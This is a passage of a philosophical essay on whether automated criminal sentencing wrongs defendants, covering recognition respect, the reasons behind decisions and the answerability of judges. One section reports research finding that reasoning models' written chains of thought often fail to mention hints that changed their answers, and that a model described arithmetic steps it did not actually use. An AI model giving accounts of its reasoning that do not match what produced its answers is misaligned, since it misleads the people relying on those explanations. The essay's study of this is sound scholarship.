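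Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, discuss two real cases in which the disrespect came from the people using a system. One concerns Eric Loomis, the offender in the Wisconsin case about risk scores. He may well have received the same sentence he would have got without the score. Rubel and colleagues think he was still wronged, because he couldn't find out how the software had assessed him and use that to argue his case.

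Their other example is IMPACT, a scoring system that Washington's public schools used in dismissing teachers. The schools fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2 per cent in 2010 and the lowest 5 per cent a year later. Much of the score came from pupils' test results, which poverty affects in ways teachers can't control. Rubel and colleagues argue that teachers couldn't reasonably endorse being judged this way, and that the schools therefore failed to respect them as people with values of their own.

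The Loomis case supports the idea that a court can disrespect a defendant without changing his sentence. But the court could have met Loomis's complaint by using a score he could inspect, and the schools could have met the teachers' complaint by measuring teaching better. Neither complaint would apply to an accurate system that people could examine, but Susienka objects to that system too.

### Which missing capacity matters

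Susienka gives several reasons why AI systems can't bear moral weight. They have no bodies, or none like human ones. They have no emotions and no self-consciousness, and they don't share the human vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. It matters which of these features the argument depends on, because a future machine might have some of them and not others.

Giving someone recognition respect takes more than embodiment, emotion, vulnerability and simple consciousness. A dog in a courtroom has all of these and may want to comfort the defendant, but it doesn't understand that she is a person to whom others owe things, and it can't take responsibility for a decision about her. It lacks moral agency, which is the ability to understand what one owes to others, to act on it and to take responsibility for what one does. Self-consciousness probably matters because without it nobody could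 think of a decision as their own.

Some of the things the dog has might still be necessary for recognition. The numb official suggests that emotion isn't, and shared vulnerability seems doubtful too. A wealthy judge may face few of the dangers that brought the woman to court, and people who believe that God judges them don't usually feel unrecognised, even though God can't be sent to prison. Having known fear and loss probably helps a judge understand what a sentence means. But then the experience matters because it leads to understanding, and there might be other ways to gain that understanding.

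Consciousness is harder to dismiss. Susienka writes that recognition requires "being seen by the other", and if a system has no experience, then in a sense nobody has seen the woman. Suppose she discovered after the trial that her judge, who had asked intelligent questions and explained the sentence kindly, had no inner life. She might feel that she had been alone in the room. It is less obvious that the sentence would have wronged her, and the case is probably too strange to prove much either way.

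Susienka's argument therefore depends mostly on moral agency, and consciousness may matter mainly because agency requires it. She anticipates the objection that she has assumed from the start that AI systems aren't agents. She accepts that many of them pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that this amounts to taking moral responsibility. She also doesn't think the greater independence of newer systems is a reason to expect them to become capable of self-reflection. She may be right about these systems, but her claim is about particular machines and could be false of later ones.

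She has another argument that doesn't depend on any of these capacities. AI systems draw on data about large numbers of people, so a defendant who deserves a judgment on her own case gets a report about people who resemble her in such things as postcode. This is a strong objection to many risk scores, but a weaker one to a system that takes in the defendant's own evidence and arguments. It also applies to much human judgment, since doctors routinely estimate a patient's chances from what happened to similar patients.

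If a future system did have moral agency, the third premise would be false of it and the argument would no longer count against it. But it would be hard to know when this had happened. Susienka worries that people who already form attachments to chatbots could be deceived, and a system trained on human writing might describe the gravity of a prison sentence very well without grasping it. On some of the views that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, any being that can function as a moral agent is a person and deserves respect itself. If so, a court could hardly justify buying such a system and making it pass sentences continuously.

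### Obligations to one another

Susienka also replies that even if AI systems could bear moral weight, people would still have to ask whether to hand their responsibilities to an agent that lacks the obligations humans have to one another. A patient might have a similar concern if a competent and kind stranger started making the decisions that belonged to her own doctor.

However, many of the obligations that Susienka emphasises come with roles that people can take on. A judge has no special duties to defendants until she is appointed. Adoptive parents may be strangers to a child until a court makes the adoption order, but afterwards their obligations are as real as any other parent's. If a machine could understand such obligations and accept them as its own, it isn't clear why it couldn't also acquire them by appointment.

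Leibo and colleagues would make this easier still. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers for practical purposes, and they think societies could give different AI systems different bundles. They point out that maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, which is useful when the owner is out of reach. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person to recognise its place in the life of the local Māori people.

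These precedents suggest that a legislature can attach legal obligations to almost anything. They don't show that those obligations carry moral weight, because a ship that a court sells to pay a debt hasn't accepted responsibility for anything. Giving legal duties to a system without moral agency would not answer Susienka's original objection. If a system did have moral agency, an appointment might be all it needed.

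Susienka could insist that the obligations she has in mind hold between human beings just because they are human, so no appointment could create them. The woman would then be entitled to a human sentencer even if some other being could understand her situation, respect her as a person and take full responsibility for her four-year sentence. But recognition respect couldn't explain that entitlement, because on Darwall's account it is a response to the fact that she is a person, and any being able to understand that fact and act on it could give her that respect. The explanation would have to lie in the relationship between her and the person who judges her.

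## Reasons: deciding correctly and deciding for the right reasons

Apart from wanting respect, the woman in the matched cases may want to know why she got four years. The judge who weighed her case chose four years because of considerations like those on the page of reasons, so the page explains that sentence. When the clerk drew lots, the page only seems to explain the sentence, because a program wrote the reasons afterwards and could have produced equally fluent ones for three years or five. It is harder to say whether the page explains the automated sentence.

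### Judging the opinion instead of the judge

Eugene Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), thinks it doesn't matter how an AI judge reaches its decisions. His test is whether its opinions persuade expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. This is a legal version of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's.

As Tasioulas points out, Volokh asks the system only for reasons that support its result, and carefully avoids asking why it reached that result. A lawyer gives reasons of this kind when she defends on appeal a ruling she had no part in making. Volokh doesn't claim that a system that passed would follow legal rules the way a person does.

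Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, recommends "outcome-thinking", which means asking what benefits people get from judges and whether machines could provide those benefits another way. He thinks it is a fallacy to assume that machines can do human work only by copying how humans do it. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and passengers don't mind because they only want to arrive. Tasioulas doubts that litigants similarly care only about the outcome.

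Volokh's test also has a weakness as a test of outcomes, because an opinion can persuade experts while leaving out the losing side's best argument, and the experts may not notice unless they also read the file. Tasioulas wrote that no system had passed the test, and *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Both objections are to existing systems, so Volokh could accept them and wait for better ones.

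### Conformity and compliance

Suppose the law forbids building on a flood plain, and a planning official refuses an application to build on a field there because he can't stand the applicant. The refusal conforms to the rule, because it is what the rule requires, but it doesn't comply with the rule, because the rule wasn't the official's reason for refusing. A colleague who sent the same letter because the map showed the field was on the flood plain would have complied.

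The applicant can't complain about the result, since an honest official would have refused him too, but he can complain that it was correct only by luck, because the official would probably have turned him down even if he had owned a dry field. Tasioulas similarly says that genuine legal reasons assure people that it was no coincidence that a decision matched the law. He adds that when officials are really guided by the law, people can predict decisions by reading it, without studying the officials' habits.

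However, a sentencing system that has matched the law in ten thousand test cases doesn't do so by coincidence. The legislature adopted it because its sentences fit the law, and could withdraw it if they stopped fitting. Similarly, a pocket calculator doesn't act out of respect for arithmetic, but its answers aren't correct by luck. So reliable conformity removes much of what was wrong with the official's refusal. Someone who still insists on compliance has to explain what is wrong with conformity that isn't accidental.

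### Four demands on an explanation

Tasioulas finds the fault in how the decision treats a person's ability to reason. People use the published law to decide what to do, and he thinks a court should in turn show them that the law justifies what it has done to them. He borrows an example from Plato's *Laws*, which describes two kinds of doctor. The free doctor explains the illness and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. The slave doctor, who has learned by trial and error, gives orders and hurries off to the next patient. Both doctors are human, so the example supports requiring an explanation more directly than it supports requiring a human decision-maker.

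Tasioulas makes four demands on an explanation of an automated decision:

1. An explanation has to exist. With some machine-learning systems even the engineers can't say why a particular result came out.
2. The people affected need access to it. A company may keep it secret to protect its product or to stop people gaming the system, or it may be too technical for anyone but specialists.
3. It has to justify the decision, and not merely describe how the decision came about.
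4. The justification has to be what actually produced the decision.

His example for the third demand is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. The researchers had picked the training pictures to create this flaw so they could test a way of detecting it. Tasioulas also mentions Lex Machina, a system that apparently predicts the outcome of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do. It uses data about more than 100,000 past cases, including the names of the judges and law firms. An accurate explanation of its predictions would therefore mention the law firm, even though a party's choice of law firm is not a reason for that party to lose.

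The woman's page of reasons is readable and justifies four years, so her complaint depends on the fourth demand. Tasioulas calls a justification that had no influence on the decision a kind of fool's gold, and notes that sometimes one system makes the decision and a separate one writes the explanation.

### When the system writes its own reasons

Tasioulas was writing mainly about deep-learning systems that classify or predict without giving legal reasons. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text, readily write reasons, and many now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. That makes the third demand much easier to meet. Researchers have begun to test whether it also meets the fourth, which is partly an empirical question.

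In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and that of DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Another Anthropic paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how a smaller model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

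Models' written reasoning reveals more about how they reach their answers when the task is harder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2025 that when a hint was too complicated for models to use without working through it in writing, their reasoning nearly always showed them using it. Legal analysis may often be complicated enough to require such written work. But at the end of the analysis, a model could choose four years over five without working through that choice in writing.

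A court could also build the system so that the sentence depends on the reasons it gives. One program could write an assessment of the offence, and a second could set the term from that assessment alone. The second program couldn't respond to the woman's accent or address if the assessment left them out, although they might still have influenced what the first program wrote. And the court could run her case a thousand times with one fact changed to see which facts affected the sentence, which nobody can do with a judge.

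People don't always know their own reasons either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but said they had chosen on quality, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them.

Tasioulas expects the objection that human judges rationalise too. He replies that a human judge can at least decide for the stated reasons, and that this possibility gives people something valuable to hope for. That isn't much comfort to a defendant whose judge was rationalising. Evidence about how a machine reaches its decisions might also one day justify the same hope about machines.

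### Judges and GPT-4o on the same appeal

One experiment shows that judges' stated reasons can be far from what moves them. In a study published in 2016, the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. They prepared four versions of the file, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether the lower court's decision fitted the precedent.

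The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but they upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character. With so few judges, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the result doesn't show that any particular judge gave false reasons. As a group, though, they seem to have fairly often given reasons that weren't the real basis for their decisions.

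In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges from the earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy didn't, the opposite of the pattern among the judges. Students in the earlier experiment had behaved much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like a judge, with little success.

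In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a different case, about which state's law governed a car accident. They reported that GPT-5 followed the law every time, while federal judges had followed it in only about half of their decisions.

The machine isn't necessarily the better judge. Posner and Saran raise the question themselves, since most people would say that the students who resembled GPT-4o weren't qualified to be judges. Perhaps experienced judges know when a precedent deserves little weight, but then we would expect them to say so in their opinions. A defendant's likeable personality is also an odd basis for deciding a war crimes appeal, unless mercy has some place there.

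Posner and Saran's online summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, concludes that AI should support human judgment instead of trying to replicate it. According to a note, the AI model Claude wrote the summary and Posner and Saran lightly edited it. Volokh would presumably tell readers to assess the argument regardless of its source, but some may still wonder whose conclusion it was.

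The results for the fourth demand are awkward for defenders of human judges, because the precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions but had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions. The defenders can reply that a fact can affect a decision without being anyone's reason for it, much as air pressure affects a barometer.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made the best-known argument of this kind in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They write mainly about autonomous weapons, but much of what they say applies to any moral decision.

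They argue first that moral judgment can't be reduced to rules. People should keep their promises unless something more important comes up, and no finite list of rules can specify what counts as more important in every case. A machine that only follows rules will therefore sometimes decide wrongly. This is a better argument against the hand-written programs of the 1980s than against language models, which learn much of what they do from examples, as children do. It is also an argument about mistakes, so it gives no grounds for complaint to someone who was sentenced correctly.

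In their second argument, they suppose that the machine makes no mistakes. They say it still can't act for the right reasons, because it either has no beliefs and desires or can't treat a moral consideration as a reason. To show why this matters, they imagine a man who joins the army because he hates a certain ethnic group. He fights in a just war and kills only enemy soldiers he is permitted to kill. Most people would think it was wrong in some way to send him, even though he does exactly what a good soldier would do.

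A judge who hates immigrants might relish sentencing one to four years in prison when the law calls for it. The immigrant surely has a complaint, even if four years is the right sentence. But this judge acts for a bad reason, while a machine, according to Purves and his co-authors, acts for no reason at all, so the two aren't necessarily equally objectionable.

Purves and his co-authors also imagine a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules despite being indifferent to moral considerations. He is more like the machine. People would object to him too, but probably because they wonder what he will do when nobody is watching or when his orders change. If they were certain he would always behave well, their objection would be much weaker. Purves and his co-authors claim only to have found a pro tanto reason against using such machines, and judging by the sociopath example, it may be a fairly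 weak one.

In *Artificial Wisdom?*, Davis (2019) gives a different reason why machines might be unable to make moral judgments. He assumes that AI will eventually surpass people at describing the world, predicting events and constructing legal arguments, but thinks it may still be unable to choose ultimate ends. Choosing them may require a first-person perspective, the point of view of someone who has to decide what to do. Science describes the world from the outside and seems unable to capture this perspective, so AI, as a product of science, may never have it.

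He offers this as the beginning of an argument, but scientists also describe human brains from the outside without finding a first-person perspective, and people have one. So a similar description of a machine can't show that the machine lacks one. Even if Davis is right, the argument doesn't establish how often a court has to choose ultimate ends. He points out that even legal positivists, who deny that the content of law ultimately depends on morality, generally accept that judges often need moral judgment to apply it. Setting a prison term probably does require some moral judgment, but the legislature has already chosen many of the ends.

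### The Martian and the syntax monster

Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) that a machine might understand everything it writes and still have the wrong kind of basis for its decisions. He imagines a universe where physics determines everything and a Martian knows the position of every particle, so it can predict, word for word, the judgment a human judge would write. In another universe, a syntax monster makes equally perfect predictions from statistical patterns in existing texts. People in both universes give these creatures the job of judging.

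The Martian orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. If the Martian answers honestly, it will say that certain particles were arranged in such a way that a human judge would have printed a judgment ordering the payment. The monster will talk about patterns of letters. Tom wants to know why he *ought* to pay, and neither reply is the right kind of answer. Afrouzi says the replies are not "responsive to normative inquiry" and thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away.

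Afrouzi argues that AI judges would be in the same position, because AI works by finding correlations. He doesn't think better technology will help. In his view, when people say that an AI decides something, they really mean it predicts what humans would regard as the right decision. His example is a system that flags hate speech on social media. Researchers found that such systems match human moderators better if they learn from people's judgments about whether a post breaks the rule, and not just whether it contains hate speech, because people are less likely to say that a post breaks the rule. Afrouzi thinks the researchers only found a better way to predict what people would say.

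Afrouzi accepts some uses of prediction. A newspaper could print the monster's economic forecasts, since an economist also works from causes and correlations. A breathalyser is also acceptable, because the demand on the driver comes from the law and the device only supplies a fact.

He also has an answer to Volokh. In many cases several outcomes would be justifiable, and nobody can say beforehand which is right. One of them becomes right partly because it came from a process people have good reason to accept. This seems to describe the woman's sentence well. But if several terms were equally justifiable, we can't call the judge's process better on the ground that it follows reasons all the way to the result.

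Someone might object that human thought also consists of processes that have nothing to do with justification, such as neurons firing. Afrouzi replies that neurons firing corresponds to the electrical activity in a computer's circuits, while human reasoning corresponds to the computer's statistical process, which contains no reasons.

The reply assumes that a machine has nothing above the level of statistics, which is what Afrouzi needs to show. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but people use them to think about contract law. Similarly, a system trained to predict what a careful judge would write may get good at it by working through the legal argument. The training explains how the system came to do this, but doesn't settle whether it now responds to reasons. Developers also train models by rewarding correct solutions, not only by having them predict what a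 person would say. Afrouzi restricts his argument to systems that rely on correlation, so he could say that it doesn't apply to a machine that really worked through legal arguments. It would then be unclear how many future AI judges the argument rules out.

The standard is also low. Afrouzi welcomes this because it means he can't be accused of idealising human judges. Mechanically applying a corrupt rule is enough to meet it, and he accepts in a footnote that even a tyrant's whim is enough. So a tyrant who gives the woman four years because he feels like it meets a standard that a careful and accurate system fails. It is hard to see why she should care much whether her sentence meets that standard.

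Afrouzi worries most about juries, which give no reasons and whose members may vote the same way for different reasons. He suggests that each juror has a reason for their vote even if the verdict has none, or that juries decide only facts. He isn't sure either reply succeeds, and says he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

### Seeing the person

A judge has to notice something before she can weigh it. Suppose a defendant apologises in a flat voice without looking up. One judge sees a man who isn't sorry, while another realises that he is autistic and speaks this way when he is upset. Some legal philosophers call this moral perception, drawing on Iris Murdoch, the novelist and philosopher, who thought that much of morality is learning to see other people justly.

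Van Grunsven (2026) argues in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* that automation threatens this kind of seeing. AI needs quantifiable data, and the things that matter about a person may not be quantifiable. Meeting a defendant face to face can make a judge stop and doubt whether the law's general categories fit that person. Courts can also get better at this kind of seeing as judges mature and new ones replace them, while a system trained on old rulings may keep repeating the old ways of seeing people.

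Judges' perception has often been poor. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, but van Grunsven reports that employers won 92 per cent of the court cases in the ten years after it took effect. She accepts that judges' perceptions may be biased, and suggests that AI could help by pointing out where judges tend to go wrong. The war crimes experiment raises a similar difficulty. The judges who responded to the sympathetic defendant may have seen him more fully, or a few well-chosen biographical details may have swayed them, and they could hardly have told which by looking harder.

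A human judge does not guarantee moral perception, either. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 made American federal judges use a grid of sentencing guidelines that took away most of their discretion, partly because some liberal legislators hoped it would reduce arbitrary differences. Officials wrote a simple computer program to do the calculations. Until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, a judge could see everything that mattered about a defendant and still have little power to act on it.

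If a perceptive judge would have noticed something about the woman in the matched cases that called for three years, the automated sentence of four years was wrong, and she can object to the outcome. If the judge would have noticed everything and still given her four years, perception would have made no difference to the sentence. She could still say that she wanted someone to see her, but that complaint is about recognition and needs an argument like Susienka's to support it. Moral perception may give courts a strong practical reason to keep human judges, especially for unusual defendants, without showing that a correct automated sentence wrongs anyone.

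### "Judge me, not people like me"

Many people who object to automated decisions share Susienka's complaint that the system judges them by data about other people. This sounds like a complaint about machines.

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with a thousand spectators, only 499 of whom have paid. The organisers pick a spectator at random and sue him for the price of a ticket. It is slightly more likely than not that he climbed over the fence, which is usually all that a civil court needs to be shown. Yet almost everyone thinks he should win, because the same evidence would count equally against each of the 499 who paid. A human judge who ruled against him would treat him as unfairly as a computer would.

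In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating someone as an individual involves two requirements. A decision-maker must give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how the person has used her autonomy to shape her life, and must not disparage her ability to choose for herself when judging what she is likely to choose. A decision-maker can meet both requirements and still use statistics. An employer who assumes that a young woman will leave to have children, and ignores what she has told him about her plans, meets neither.

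A sentencing system could meet the first condition by taking full account of what the woman has done with her life. The second is harder to apply, since it isn't obvious that a system without attitudes can disparage anyone. But a court might disparage her, with or without software, for example by lengthening her sentence because people with her background tend to reoffend, as though she couldn't choose not to.

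Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, thinks part of the complaint still holds. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* he discusses individual justice, the idea that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits and not by generalising from earlier cases. An algorithm has to generalise. More data about a person makes the group she is compared with smaller, but she is still compared with a group. Binns concludes that only human judgment can provide individual justice. He also sees a drawback, because letting people depart from an algorithm in some cases can mean treating similar cases differently.

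The usual reply is that humans generalise too. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends generalisation in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Even an eyewitness's testimony is useful only because people who say they saw something usually did. A judge who believes the woman is sorry relies on what other defendants have shown about how sorry people behave. Afrouzi mentions that a court may be allowed to consider the link between a defendant's criminal record and the risk of reoffending, but forbidden to consider a similar link with race. Courts have drawn such lines between acceptable and unacceptable evidence for human judges, and they could draw them for machines.

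Binns could answer that a judge can recognise a reason nobody has given before. Suppose the woman committed her offence in circumstances unlike those of any earlier case. A good judge can see why those circumstances matter, while a system that only compares cases may miss them or give them the wrong weight. This is a serious concern about existing systems, and it might justify letting defendants with unusual cases go before a judge. But the woman would then be complaining that the system overlooked something important about her, and she could make the same complaint about a judge who overlooked it.

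## Answerability: who takes responsibility for the decision in this case

Suppose the automated sentence met every demand about reasons, so that the page was accurate, the reasons on it had produced the four-year sentence, and the system had overlooked nothing about the woman. Tasioulas thinks she would still lack something, because nobody would have taken responsibility for her sentence. He thinks this applies even to older, rule-based software, whose rules engineers can state in ordinary language.

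### Standing behind a ruling

Tasioulas argues that a judge makes three commitments: to the law as a source of reasons for her and the litigants to act, to deciding cases in line with it, and, in each case, to a particular ruling as the one the law supports. She can do this because she can step back, weigh the reasons and make up her mind. That is why she can take responsibility for the ruling, and why the litigants and the community can ask her to answer for it. He argues that a machine can't commit itself to anything because it can't step back and ask whether to serve this legal system at all. He thinks the same would be true of much more capable systems if they still pursued goals that someone else had given them.

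He points to litigants who lose but still value having had an answerable judge, and to people who want their day in court even when they expect to lose. Volokh thinks a judge's oath and sense of responsibility matter only as means to fair and sound results.

The example of the losing litigant doesn't settle whether answerability has value of its own. A patient can value her hospital's practice of double-checking prescriptions even after it misses an error, because the practice usually works. A litigant who thinks the judge got the law wrong might value answerability for the same reason, if judges who have to answer for their rulings usually take more care.

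The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas quotes, offers more direct evidence. She reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm, but Tasioulas finds some wisdom in the offenders' preference. However, some errors favour the offender, so an offender might reasonably choose a human judge in the hope of leniency. The evidence would be better if defendants still wanted the judge when they knew that the machine was more lenient.

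The intrinsic claim has some appeal outside the courts, too. When a patient dies in an operation even though nobody made a mistake, the family often want the surgeon to talk to them herself. A leaflet with the same information wouldn't be enough, though they aren't necessarily looking for someone to blame.

### The responsibility gap is a different problem

According to a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. Philosophers now call a similar worry the responsibility gap: when an automated system makes a harmful mistake, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for it.

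In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze explains how the responsibility gap arises. On a standard view, people are responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that caused it and could have known what they were doing. If a bank's system wrongly refuses a loan, perhaps no employee controlled the refusal, and if the system is opaque, perhaps nobody could have predicted it. Because large teams build and run these systems, each person's contribution may also be too small to justify much blame.

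The woman has a different complaint, because four years is the right sentence and nobody can be blamed for an error. Tasioulas says the problem is less a lack of responsibility than the lack of a certain kind of responsibility. A remedy for the gap may therefore not help her. Goetze mentions a proposal by Helen Nissenbaum, a pioneer of computer ethics, to make software developers legally liable for harm their products cause even when they have done nothing wrong. Nissenbaum's proposal might compensate the borrower, but the woman hasn't suffered a mistake for which she could be compensated.

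### The people who built and adopted the system

One could object that people do answer for the automated sentence. Legislators voted for the system, engineers chose the model and the training data, and officials judged that it worked well enough to use. Citizens can ask all of them to justify what they did.

Tasioulas accepts that this point is vitally important. He replies that taking responsibility for a system, which often produces decisions nobody anticipated, is different from deciding a particular case and taking responsibility for that decision. The designers answer to everyone the system affects, as a group, while a judge answers to this woman for her sentence. If she asks a legislator why she got four years, he can explain why he voted for the system, but he may know nothing about her.

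Goetze would ask more of the people behind the system. When a child breaks something, people expect the parents to apologise and help put things right, even though the parents neither controlled nor foresaw what the child did. Goetze thinks developers and the institutions that use their systems have a similar duty. They should be available to explain a system's decisions, apologise for its mistakes and replace the system if nobody can explain it.

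This would bring them closer to the woman, since somebody would have to talk to her about her case. But parents can take responsibility for a window their child broke without having broken it themselves, and an engineer can likewise explain the woman's sentence without having judged that she deserves it.

### A mandatory sentence and a fixed tariff

Some human decisions also lack the personal answerability that Tasioulas describes. Suppose the legislature had set a mandatory four-year term for the woman's offence. A judge finds her guilty and imposes the term, though he thinks it too long. If she asks why she got four years instead of three, he can only point to the statute. The legislators who chose the length had never heard of her, so they have only the general responsibility that Tasioulas thinks is not enough. Many people object to mandatory sentences, but usually because the sentences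 are too harsh or don't allow for unusual cases.

Tasioulas could reply that the judge still stands behind the ruling that the law requires this term for this woman, and that he chooses to go on serving that law. Some judges resign instead, which a sentencing system can't do. J. Lawrence Irving, an American federal judge, announced in 1990 that he was resigning in protest at sentencing rules he considered unjust. So even a judge with no choice about the term answers for part of the decision, although not for the length of the term, which is what the woman is most likely to ask about.

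A clerk who applies a fixed tariff has even less to answer for. If a taxpayer files a return ten days late, the clerk looks up the fine in a table and only has to defend having read the right row. The taxpayer would lose hardly anything if software did the same job. The low stakes partly explain this, but suppose the table contained prison terms and the clerk looked up the woman's four years. She still wouldn't think he had taken responsibility for her sentence, even though he is human and could resign if he disliked the work. Any complaint she had would be the same if a program read the table.

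The legislators who wrote the table can answer her better, because they can defend the judgment they made in advance about offences like hers. Legislators who adopt an unpredictable machine-learning system have made no such judgment. Tasioulas's reply to the designers is therefore most convincing for systems whose results nobody can foresee. He also means it to cover software with readable rules, but it is much weaker there.

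### Resentment, blame and gratitude

Holding people responsible involves feelings as well as demands for reasons. In *Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 lecture, the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1963) discussed how much people care about the attitudes behind what others do to them. A clumsy helper who treads on a man's hand may hurt him as much as an enemy who does it out of contempt, but the man will resent the enemy in a way he won't resent the helper. Similarly, people feel grateful for a benefit that someone meant them to have, but not for one that was only a side effect.

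What Strawson calls reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show one another. Someone who says "they left him no alternative" is arguing that a man doesn't deserve resentment for this injury, although he is still the sort of being who could deserve it. Saying "he's only a child" implies that resenting him is out of place altogether. Towards someone like this, people tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which they manage, treat or avoid him but don't really quarrel or reason with him.

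The judge who has to impose a mandatory term can say that the law left him no alternative. A sentencing system is more like a child, or even less suitable than a child as a target for praise or blame. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, give the example of an autopilot that steers a ship to safety. The crew might be impressed or happy, but they wouldn't admire it as they would a skilled captain.

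Sparks and Jayaram support automating many official decisions, but they suspect it could damage equality in this respect. When an official judges the woman, she can judge him in return by blaming or resenting him. They point out that a caste system is unequal partly because the lower castes may not blame the upper castes for anything. They also think blame gives people some influence. Officials who can be blamed have to take that into account, so the people they decide about help to settle how the law applies to them. People can criticise an automated system, but resenting one makes no sense unless it is advanced enough to have something like a will.

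The caste comparison is less helpful than it looks. Upper-caste people do things that deserve blame, and custom protects them from it. Nobody can sensibly blame a storm either, but that doesn't make it anyone's social superior. Being unable to blame a machine seems to matter for equality mainly when it lets people who deserve blame avoid it. Sparks and Jayaram worry about this because the further designers are from a decision, the more easily they can say that they couldn't have foreseen it. That claim will sometimes be true and sometimes a poor excuse.

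Blame may also influence officials very unequally, depending on who expresses it. A judge might care a great deal about reproach from an articulate businessman and hardly notice it from a frightened teenager. In the war crimes experiment, the judges were kinder to the likeable defendant.

### Whether complaint without blame is enough

Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure that people need to be able to blame those who decide about them. They imagine a marriage in which the partners share decisions equally and can contest them, but never feel resentment or expect it. Such a marriage seems to lack something essential. But they add that society isn't like a marriage, and that being able to complain about a decision may be enough.

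Suppose a sentencing system gives the woman five years because it misreads the date of an old conviction. She complains, and a court reduces the term to four. If a judge had misread the date because he was checking the football scores, she would want an apology as well as a correction. If he had read the file carefully but the handwriting was bad, she would have nobody to blame, and few people would think she was worse off for that. Being unable to identify a culprit is a problem only if somebody was at fault. With an automated system, that might be an engineer who skipped a test or a minister who ignored a warning, and she needs a way to find out.

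When the sentence is correct and everyone has been careful, the defendant has nothing to complain about and nobody to blame. A human judge would give her only the assurance that she could have resented him if he had treated her badly. She may value that assurance, but its absence does not seem to be a serious wrong.

Gratitude may be a better reason to want a judge. If a judge sentences a young man to two years instead of six because she believes he will change, he may feel grateful and try to deserve her trust. If a system gave him the same sentence, he would be relieved, but nobody would have trusted him. This is an advantage of human judges, and it might reduce reoffending, but it doesn't follow that defendants have a right to someone they can be grateful to.

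### Adding a human reviewer

Courts and companies might try to make someone answerable by having a person approve each decision, but the signed sentence shows how little approval can achieve. If the woman asks the judge who signed it why she got four years, he can say only that the system produced that figure. He can answer for signing the sentence without reading it, but that isn't the same as answering for the sentence itself.

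Reading the file wouldn't be enough either if the judge couldn't change the result, because he would be in much the same position as the clerk with the table. To answer for the sentence, he has to know the case, form his own view of why four years is right, and be free to choose another term. If he does all this and agrees with the system, he can answer for the sentence as fully as a judge who worked without one. But the decision is then no longer automated, since a human has exercised judgment on the case. A court could offer this review only to defendants who asked for it, so that those who value an answerable judge would get one and everyone else would get a quicker decision.

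Many reviewers rarely disagree with the system. VioGén, a Spanish system, estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Police officers may overrule its scores, but The New York Times reported in 2024 that they accept about 95 per cent of them. Careful officers would accept about that many if the scores were right 95 per cent of the time, so the figure doesn't show that the officers aren't thinking. It matters more whether reviewers disagree in the right cases.

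In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused software to show staff some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. So human reviewers can exercise real judgment. But these staff also had information from the calls, and a reviewer who sees little besides the system's output would find it much harder to notice a mistake.

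A reviewer without the time or information to disagree may still get the blame for a bad decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. A judge who signs decisions after two minutes with each file mostly gives defendants someone to be angry with. That is unfair to him, and the woman still has no one who can explain why she deserves four years.

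### Agency laundering

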